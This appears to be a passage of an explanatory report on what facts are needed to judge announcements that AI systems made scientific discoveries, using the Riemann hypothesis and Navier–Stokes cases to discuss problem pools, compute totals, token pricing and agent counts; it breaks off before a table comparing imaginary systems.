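# What must be disclosed to judge a claim that AI made a scientific discovery

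## What a discovery claim asserts and which facts bear on it

A claim that AI made a scientific discovery is an announcement, usually by a company or research group, that an AI system, alone or with people's help, found something true that nobody knew before. Recent examples include proofs of open conjectures, faster algorithms and candidate drugs. The announcements often include totals. A September 2026 TechSpot story on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems*, led with the number of agents and the 88 hours they took. Such figures are hard to interpret without other facts, which the announcer may not publish.

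The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good first case because outsiders have checked one side of it unusually well and know little about the other. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that describe how the prime numbers are distributed lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

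A day later, the developers and users of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. They checked that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, and dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Two independent comparison tools found that the theorem Alpöge proved matches Mathlib's statement exactly, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

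None of this explains how the proof came about. Alpöge gives part of that history in a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the matching situation in the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers about six weeks and starts from a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis...*, points out that he did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Readers of the headlines also can't tell how many approaches failed in those weeks, how many other famous problems Anthropic's staff gave to the same model, or whether a different mathematician would have succeeded.

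Even the most widely repeated page count was wrong. Alpöge had said the written-out proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke, that the real figure is about 60,000, and that he expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

### Two claims in one announcement

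An announcement of this kind makes two claims. The result claim is that a finding is true and new: the theorem holds, or the compound works, and nobody had shown it before. The capability claim is that an AI system can produce such findings with some reliability, at some cost and with some independence from people. The Lean certificate settles the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, but as evidence for the capability claim it shows only that Alpöge and Claude, working together, produced such a finding once.

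A claim that a result is new needs its own evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that the literature already contained the answers, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed. Here the capability claim failed along with the result claim, because finding a forgotten paper, though useful, is a different skill from solving an open problem.

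The further facts a reader needs depend on how the finding came to be accepted. Suppose a system fails on 999 conjectures and then proves the thousandth in Lean, with the theorem stated faithfully. The theorem is true regardless of the earlier failures. But the failures matter a great deal for the capability claim, because a system that solves one problem in a thousand is much less capable than one that solves most of the problems people give it.

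Suppose a system searches a health database for a blood marker correlated with a disease, runs 5,000 analyses, and reports the strongest correlation. Researchers commonly accept a correlation if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If no marker in the database is related to the disease, about 250 of the 5,000 analyses (5,000 × 0.05) will still pass this test, and the strongest result may look impressive. A reader who is told only about that result can't tell whether it arose by chance. In this case the number of attempts is part of the evidence for the result, at least until someone tests that marker again on fresh data.

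The cases differ because Lean checks every step of the proof, so what preceded the proof doesn't affect the result. The 5% rule limits only how often chance alone produces a passing result in a single analysis, and each further analysis is another opportunity for that to happen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, lists picking a result afterwards from many attempts among the reasons a finished manuscript may not amount to a discovery.

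In much of science, testing a claim is more like testing the blood marker than checking the theorem. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare how long different tests take. Proof software returns a result within seconds. In materials research, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must still interpret the resulting measurement. The weaker the test, the more of a finding's history a reader needs before believing it. This also applies to mathematics and programming when the test can accept a wrong answer.

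### One problem, from selection to publication

Three months before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic described how a smaller result was produced, in enough detail to show all the parts of such a system working. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced a proof that raises the figure to 67.2%.

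The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, chose the Riemann hypothesis and asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The hypothesis is therefore part of the problem pool, which means all the problems on which people tried the system, including those it failed. Anthropic's post describes this one problem and gives no count of any others, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it. A success rate is the share of the problem pool, or of runs, that ended in a correct result under a stated definition of success. The definition must be stated because this attempt failed if success meant resolving the hypothesis, as Sumner had requested, but succeeded if the new bound counts, which he had not asked for.

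The system consisted of a model and a harness. A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Here it was an unreleased research version of Claude. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, scoring and rules for retrying and stopping. Sumner used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. According to Bisht and colleagues, research harnesses tend to share literature search, tools for running code, a division of labour that usually includes a critic, repeated revision in answer to that critic, and a shared memory.

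An agent is one running copy of a model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, towards a goal. Claude coordinated about 60 agents, which together ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) instead applies "agent" to its whole Co-Scientist system, which directs many subagents. A count of agents therefore means little unless the announcer explains what they counted as an agent.

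Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic reports 31 million output tokens, or about 23 million words. This counts only the text the agents wrote, not what they read.

A run is one execution of the whole system on one problem, from first prompt to final output. In this case, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and the second effort, which lasted a day and a half, produced the bound. The success rate is 50% if the two efforts count as separate runs and 100% if they count as one.

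Each of the 650 ideas was a candidate, a possible answer that the system generates and may keep or discard. The search space is the set of candidates that the system could have generated and considered. Nobody can write down that set for ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. The search space is clearer for other systems, such as AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a problem as code, along with a way to score solutions. AlphaEvolve then generates many algorithms, keeps the highest scorers and derives the next generation from them, so its search space is the range of programs it could write.

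The last item is the checker, which decides whether a candidate counts as correct. It can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a test program, an experiment, a person or another model. The zeta result went through several checks. Agents tested claims numerically against known zeros, which can show that a claim is false but cannot prove it true. They looked for counterexamples and re-proved the result from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it, which tested only its novelty. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied and validated the argument. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper; Goldston co-wrote some of the earlier work that the proof builds on. Finally, Claude and another Anthropic employee wrote a Lean version.

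After the problem was chosen, Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped, so even the encouragement bears on what the system needed.

### What each disclosure is for

The table sorts the facts by the claim they bear on. Facts marked "Both, if luck can pass" bear on the capability claim in every case. They also bear on the result claim if the checker might accept a candidate that passed by luck, as with the blood marker, but not if the checker is a sound proof assistant.

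| Disclosure | Question it answers | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement of the finding | Is it the finding in the headline? | Both |
| Search of earlier literature | Is it new? | Both |
| Checker, and what it examined | Is it correct? | Both |
| Model and version | Which system did it, and can others use it? | Capability |
| Harness | How much came from the software around the model? | Capability |
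| Human help | What did people choose, suggest or correct? | Capability |
| Tokens, hours and money | What did a success cost, failures included? | Capability |
| Number and roles of agents | How did the system divide the work? | Capability |
| Problem pool and failed runs | How often does it succeed? | Both, if luck can pass |
| Search space, candidates tried and selection rule | Could the best candidate have won by chance? | Both, if luck can pass |

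### Who needs the answers

Scientists in the field first need to know whether the result claim is true, because they will build on the finding, but they may want more than a true result. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that a machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, whereas mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs for ideas they can grasp and share. This criticism concerns the result's value and gives no reason to doubt that the theorem holds.

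Laboratory scientists most need to know which of a system's suggestions deserve an experiment. According to Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. It gave him five ranked explanations, and the first matched an unpublished finding that had taken his team most of a decade. Penadés could recognise the right answer because he already had it, but a scientist without it would have five candidates to test and would want to know how often the system's first choice is right.

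Reviewers have to judge the finding from what its producers disclose, which is often not the part they need. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with any account of how someone had checked that the results were new.

Funders need to know what a confirmed result costs, including the failures and the laboratory tests. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total even as the price of a given capability falls. Prize-givers have to consider how much a human contributed as well as whether the result is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but has yet to decide whether a mathematician who worked with an AI model can receive it, according to Weisberg (2026), in *Who Will Get the Prize for Solving the Riemann Hypothesis, the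 Mathematician or the AI?*

Forecasters of AI progress depend most on the capability claim but have the least information about it. Binder tried to estimate how much computation went into recent AI solutions to open problems. He found usable data for only about ten, and he calls the estimates highly uncertain because the companies do not release the relevant figures.

Some forecasters think a discovery claim can be judged despite the missing problem pool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to suit AI, but that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He has a point, because a company cannot pick its target after the fact if others picked it first. But *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) treats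 whether the ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming as an open question.

Naming a target in advance does not establish a success rate either. Anthropic's staff made at least two attempts on the hypothesis with Claude in 2026. Sumner's attempt, in which a non-mathematician offered encouragement, failed. A specialist mathematician chose the approach in Alpöge's attempt, which succeeded about three months after Anthropic reported the failed one. The model and the amount of computing may have changed in between, so readers cannot tell from these two attempts how much of the difference in outcome was due to the mathematician.

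## Compute: what totals of tokens, hours and money mean

The totals in a discovery announcement describe compute, the computing work that went into the result. In September 2026, OpenAI gave several totals for the Navier–Stokes problem, along with an account of how the work went. Readers can use the account to test what the totals imply and see which calculations it doesn't support.

### The Navier–Stokes run in order

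The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a breakdown in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its official formulation offers four statements to prove, two in which the motion always stays smooth (A and B) and two in which it can break down (C and D).

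The order of events below comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other prominent problems. (Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician whose work lay behind the rumours, later questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from it.)

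The researchers divided the agents into groups of varying size. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

The researchers also assigned some problems they thought were easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a singularity can form with no outside force acting on the fluid. This surprised the researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts.

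The researchers later made two more interventions, at times OpenAI doesn't give. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts from them. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

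The proof arrived on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. It shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity while the fluid's energy stays finite (statements C and D). GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion output tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion (43%) of the tokens.

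### What an average per agent assumes

Dividing 130 billion tokens by 10,000 agents gives an average of 13 million tokens each, or nearly 10 million words. If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote an average of about 41 tokens a second.

The average number of tokens per agent depends on how many agents there were, and OpenAI gives only an order of magnitude. With 5,000 agents the average doubles to 26 million tokens, and with 20,000 it halves to 6.5 million. The figure of 10,000 also describes agents running at the same time. If some stopped and new ones replaced them, more than 10,000 took part and the average was lower.

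The rate per second also assumes that all the agents ran from start to finish. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes roughly 10,000 agents working across about 88 hours. OpenAI's account makes this unlikely, since the researchers moved agents to the problem only after seeing the Euler solution. That solution took about 50 hours, so at most 38 hours remained after the move. If the agents wrote all 130 billion tokens in those 38 hours, they averaged about 95 tokens a second each. The run probably fell between these two cases, with a smaller group at first and a larger one later, but OpenAI hasn't published hourly agent counts.

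Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the wrong starting date for the agents. It reports that they started on 28 August and finished within 88 hours, which would put the proof on 1 September at the latest, but 28 August was the day training began.

The average of 13 million also depends on the assumption that the winning group wrote all 130 billion tokens. OpenAI attributes the total to "the process of resolving the Navier–Stokes problem", which could include the groups that worked on statements A and B, and perhaps the Euler work. If so, the winning group's average is lower.

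There were about 48,000 output tokens for each of the 2.7 million messages, roughly the length of a short novel. OpenAI doesn't define a message, but agents are unlikely to have sent each other millions of messages that long, so most of the output was probably reasoning, drafts and code that stayed with the agent that wrote it.

### Tokens written, read and read again

Output tokens, the text a model writes, usually include reasoning that comes before the answer and that the provider may not show to users, but some counts leave this hidden reasoning out. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of how well agents can speed up the software that runs AI models, counts only visible output tokens and reports 36 million over 150 runs. OpenAI doesn't say whether its count includes hidden reasoning, though 48,000 tokens per message would be hard to explain without it.

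Input tokens are the text a model reads, including instructions, files, messages from other agents and the results of running code. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the conversation so far each time. The provider stores intermediate results to avoid processing the same text from scratch, and it counts text whose results it can reuse as cached input tokens.

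Cached tokens can outnumber all others in agents' work. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which used 993 million tokens. Cached input made up 94.8% of the total and output only 0.36%, or about 260 cached tokens for each output token. Cached text per step grew about fivefold over a long session because each new task carried over the conversation from earlier ones.

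A token total can vary widely depending on whether it includes cached input. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents designed and tested 716 statistical models. The work used about 2.96 billion tokens including cached input, but only 69 million counting just what the agents wrote or processed for the first time. Comparing the larger figure with another project's output tokens would overstate the difference by a factor of about 40.

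OpenAI did not publish the number of input tokens, new or cached, for the Navier–Stokes run. That number could be large. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens, which is the most text that model can take into account at once. If the internal model has a similar limit, an agent that wrote 13 million tokens must have discarded or summarised its earlier work at least a dozen times, and read something back each time to continue.

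Tokens are even harder to count when an agent delegates tasks to subagents. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only each subagent's last internal call, so it understated the subagents' tokens tenfold. This barely changed their energy estimate because the engineer's agent delegated little, but the same error could distort the total for a system made up mostly of subagents. A company that reports tokens for thousands of agents should state whether it counted every call each agent made.

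### Hours, chips and operations

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and finish. It shows how long somebody had to wait, which matters to a laboratory with a deadline, but not how much work went on in parallel. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The Euler solution took more than half as much wall-clock time but only about 5,000 agent-hours. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) rejects wall-clock time as a measure of long research runs for this reason and counts cumulative input and output tokens instead. Token counts are comparable within the paper's experiments because the model and settings stay fixed, but a token from one company's model may take many times as much computing as a token from another's.

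Chip-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they were in use, measure the physical resource more closely. An outsider cannot derive them from the Navier–Stokes totals, because one copy of a model serves many requests at once and may occupy many chips. Suppose each copy served 16 agents, the number Vartziotis and colleagues assume in their energy model. Ten thousand agents would then need 625 copies. Running those copies for 88 hours would take 440,000 chip-hours if each occupied eight chips, or 3.5 million if each occupied 64. A chip-hour total should also come with the type of chip, since a newer processor does more in an hour.

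Counting arithmetic operations, the additions and multiplications that chips carry out, allows comparison across hardware. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's internal numbers used to process that token. By this rule, 130 billion output tokens would need about 2.6 × 10²² operations for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and ten times as many for one with a trillion. These figures exclude input tokens and the extra work of consulting a long context. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the internal model, so the calculation can't go further.

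Estimates of electricity use can be very uncertain even with a full token log. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that the engineer's ten weeks of work used about 250 kilowatt-hours, while EcoLogits, an existing estimator that ignores input tokens, gave about 10. The researchers had to guess the models' sizes, and nobody has tested either method against metered electricity for such long contexts.

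OpenAI used a different unit in October 2026, when it released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". This gives users of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service, a feel for the scale. But an hour of Pro thinking doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens or to an hour of the run's actual time, and the announcement gives no conversion. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) roughly estimate that the three hours equal 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Over three hours, that is about 93 to 1,850 tokens a second, and the high end suggests several streams of text at once.

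Still, the unit is good enough for some purposes. Leech and colleagues conclude that the average result cannot have come from a swarm of 10,000 agents, and their range is narrow enough to support that. But the conclusion doesn't apply to every result. OpenAI said it did not use its standard procedure for the most prominent one, a theorem restricting where the zeros of the zeta function can lie, and the average doesn't show how much more compute that result may have taken.

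### From tokens to dollars

The easiest way to price tokens is to multiply their number by the public price per token. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) did this on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens, so 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million. He added that the internal model's cost structure was unknown.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison's figure covers every problem the agents attempted, so the comparable figure for Navier–Stokes alone is 130 billion tokens at $50 per million, or $6.5 million. This agrees with the executives' estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because "millions" is a wide range and the executives may have meant something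 other than the list price. OpenAI's actual cost consists of chips, electricity and the income it gave up by not renting those chips to customers. That could be well below the list price, which normally includes a profit, or above it if the internal model is much larger than Astra.

The list price depends on how fast the response must be and how long the prompt is. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for work that can wait and double for fast responses, and it raises the output price by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The table applies several prices to the same output. Its last row adds input tokens in the proportions that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, with about 260 cached tokens read and 13 newly stored for each output token. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $1 per million for cached tokens and $12.50 per million for storing new ones, the input costs far more than the output.

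| Pricing assumption | Navier–Stokes: 130 billion output tokens | All problems: 300 billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, half-price rate, output only | $3.25 million | $7.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard rate, output only | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast rate, output only | $13 million | $30 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard rate, output only | $5.2 million | $12 million |
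| GPT-6 Astra, standard rate, with input in the engineer's proportions | $62 million | $143 million |

The last row illustrates how much the missing input could matter. It is probably an overestimate, because a programming agent reads a lot of code and writes short replies, whereas an agent working on a proof may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it reads anything new.

The row for GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a dollar figure needs a date. The model was released in November 2026, about ten weeks after the run. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts it at $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input fell further, from $1 to $0.40, as Willison noted at the time. For work with the engineer's mix of tokens, the bill would fall by about 42%, about twice the reduction in the output price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*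 adds that the new models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, which may lower the bill further.

A company can also quote one model's tokens at another model's price. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, found with an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* prices the tokens used to find each solution at less than $2,000, using the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI has since listed Sol at $20 per million output tokens, so $2,000 would buy 100 million. The same tokens would cost $5,000 at the price OpenAI later set for Astra. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't work out the number of tokens from "$2,000" alone without knowing which model's prices were used, the date and the mix of input and output.

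### What a total may leave out

OpenAI's total of 300 billion tokens includes work on problems the agents didn't solve, which many announcements leave out. Nobody knew at the launch which problem would be solved, so somebody planning a similar effort would have to budget for the full 300 billion rather than the 130 billion a headline might give. For the ten summer results, Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Without that number, the average cost of a solved problem is unknown.

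A total may also leave out earlier work that made the result possible. The researchers used the Euler solution to decide where to put their agents and included it in the prompts, but OpenAI gives no token count for it. If the 100 agents on the Euler problem each wrote at the 41 tokens a second calculated above, they produced about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, worth about $37,000 at Astra's output price. That would be less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, so leaving it out would hardly change the total cost. But anyone who tried to repeat the run without the Euler solution might need a far larger budget, or might fail.

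Writing the Lean version, or formalization, also takes compute. OpenAI reports that this took 17 hours but gives no token count or number of agents. GPT-6 Astra did the work, so the totals for the internal model's agents may not include it. For the ten summer results, OpenAI explicitly left formalization out of the price. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as explaining that it prepared the manuscripts and the formal versions after the step it had priced.

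Agents also use ordinary computers. At OpenAI's public rates, the smallest container, a rented space in which an agent can run code, costs $0.03 for 20 minutes. Running 10,000 of them for 88 hours would cost about $79,000, which is small compared with the cost of the tokens. The largest container costs $1.92 for 20 minutes, so the same number running for the same time would cost about $5 million. The agents probably needed little of this computing for mathematics. In a field where each candidate requires a long simulation or a laboratory test, the tokens could be the smaller part of the total cost.

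Totals rarely include people's time. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, moved the agents, and decided when to merge the groups' findings. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by mathematicians at OpenAI. A week of a few people's salaries is small compared with millions of dollars of computing, but for a result that used $2,000 of tokens, a week of one expert's time could be the largest expense.

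The hardest decision is whether to count training. It usually makes sense to exclude it when estimating the cost of one more result, because the model already exists and will have many other uses. An estimate of what it would take to reach this capability from nothing has to include it. The distinction is less clear for the Navier–Stokes run, because training continued while the agents worked and they received the improved model partway through. OpenAI doesn't report how the 130 billion tokens divide between the two versions, so we can't determine exactly which model found the proof at what cost.

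### Success as a function of budget

A larger budget can make a weaker system look stronger. Suppose one system solves a given problem in 1% of runs and another in 30%. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success in a single run. The first system therefore has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 runs, which is higher than the second system's 30% chance in a single run. If the first succeeds and the second doesn't, readers who don't know how many runs each system had will wrongly conclude that the first is better.

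Equal budgets are fairer, but the ranking can still depend on the size of the budget. *Infrathon* gave each model the same number of chip-hours. After a quarter of the budget, OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 on the benchmark's average ranking score. Halfway through, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0.

A curve of success against budget avoids this problem by showing the result at every budget up to some limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, the researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran each of six models five times on every task under each of two conditions. After each answer, the system told the model whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. The researchers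 allowed 10 million tokens per run on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for which published tests typically allow about 1 million, and 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge where the usual limit is 64,000.

On both of these tests, scores kept rising well past the usual limit. Extra tokens helped less on some of the others. Newer models generally gained more at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the curve and the rules of the test, and comparing models at matched budgets.

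Their curves are rough in places (the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems), and all the tasks had known answers. In fields without a fast checker such as Lean, there is no feedback on correctness during a run, so a curve measured with feedback would be too optimistic.

Allowing a system more steps does not always improve its score. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested the model GLM-4.5 on three exploration games, with 32 runs at each step limit. In one game the average score reached 7.30 at 125 steps and fell to 6.56 at 150. In another the model did best with 25 steps, the lowest limit tested. The paper attributes the decline to agents accumulating more information than they could organise. The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models handle long runs better, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a system that failed on a problem would have solved it with ten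 times the tokens.

How a system divides its budget also affects its results. *Infrathon* compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs using the same total chip-hours. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with the long run on three and with the shorter runs on the other three. A total of 130 billion tokens is therefore an incomplete description, because one group of 10,000 agents could have a different chance of success from 100 separate groups of 100 using the same number of tokens.

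A large total also does not show that a problem was hard. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive runs on a programming problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest runs on the same problem. Changing the harness can make a larger difference. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), it raised one model's use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of research on programming agents, reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones and that token use correlates only weakly with experts' ratings of difficulty. We know Navier–Stokes was hard because mathematicians had failed to solve it for 90 years. The 130 billion tokens add little evidence of difficulty, since OpenAI's researchers moved agents onto the problem because it looked promising, and the agents might have succeeded with fewer tokens.

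For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI has published only one data point, a success at about 130 billion output tokens. It is unknown whether 10 billion would usually have been enough, or whether ten more runs of the same size would all have failed. Each full repetition to find out would cost about $6.5 million at Astra's price, and the testers would have to keep the published proof away from the agents.

For the October release, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, at an average of three Pro-hours per result. If OpenAI published the compute used on each solved problem, and the compute used on each of the others before the attempt stopped, anyone could plot how many problems the model had solved after one, three or ten hours.

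## Agent counts: what the number of agents shows

A system can use the same number of tokens whether it runs one agent or thousands, so an agent count describes only how the system divided its work. People who announce discoveries often publish an agent count without explaining what they counted.

Kosmos is a system that searches a scientist's dataset for new findings. Somebody announcing its discoveries could truthfully credit two agents, ten, about 200 or about 1,400, depending on what they count. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe two kinds of agent, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature. The system works in cycles of up to ten tasks, with one agent per task. A full run starts about 200 agents on average, and the paper covers seven runs.

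The peak count, ten in this case, is the largest number of agents running at the same time. The total count, about 200, includes every agent the system started during the run. The gap can be wider in a long project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents to write a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer's processor. The work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. If each session counts as a new agent, the total is more than a hundred times the peak.

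Whoever announces a discovery also has to decide whether to count sub-agents. One agent that starts 50 sub-agents could appear in a headline as one agent or as 51.

Adding up agents from separate runs makes a system look larger than it was. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a system called Station three times on each of three research tasks. Each of the nine runs began with six agents, so 54 took part, but each agent could work only with the others in its own run.

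### What another agent adds

What an extra agent contributes depends on how the system arranges its agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements that differ in which agents can communicate with each other.

When agents work on the same problem without any contact, each new agent is another try. Extra tries are useful if a checker can identify a correct answer among them. For example, if Lean checks 10,000 attempted proofs, one correct proof is enough. But if the agents produce 10,000 explanations of a disease and there is no quick test, the extra tries may only add more candidates.

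A coordinator can instead split the problem among workers. Adding a worker then helps only if there is a separate part for it to do, and it gives the coordinator one more set of results to read and combine.

Agents can also work as peers, exchanging findings and criticism. A new peer may bring an idea or catch a mistake, but the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six agents and about 50 million for 10,000. Large groups therefore need some way to share work without everyone messaging everyone else. Station's agents publish papers that the others can read. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban built a market in which agents propose mathematical statements, offer bounties for proofs and compete to collect them.

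Kim and colleagues' fourth arrangement is a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct contact between workers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and responses, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### One success among 10,000 tries

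If *n* agents work independently and each has a chance *p* of solving the problem, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated runs.

With 10,000 agents and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though almost every agent fails. The chance would be about 50% if *p* were 1 in 14,400, and about 5% if it were 1 in 195,000.

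We would also expect at least one of 10,000 agents to succeed if *p* were one half. Somebody who can run only one agent would then succeed half the time, whereas they would almost certainly fail if *p* were very small. The announcer could narrow down *p* by letting every agent finish and reporting how many succeeded. If exactly one did, the best estimate of *p* would be 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. This calculation isn't possible if the operators stopped all the agents at the first success.

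This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's run of about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, because those agents exchanged messages. It could apply to groups of agents if the groups were independent, but OpenAI's researchers passed insights between the groups. Agents working alone might not have found the proof in any realistic number of tries.

### When agents fail together

Agents that share a model and a prompt tend to find the same problems easy or impossible. The formula can still hold for a single problem, where *p* has one value and the agents differ only by chance. But using an average *p* across many problems to predict what a larger team would solve gives the wrong answer.

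Suppose three imaginary systems attempt the same 100 problems, and a single agent in each solves 10 on average. The first system's agents have a 10% chance on every problem. The second's have a 50% chance on 20 problems and no chance on the other 80, perhaps because those need an idea that the model never produces. The third's have a 49.6% chance on 20 problems and a 0.1% chance on the other 80. The table shows the average number of problems that at least one agent solves.

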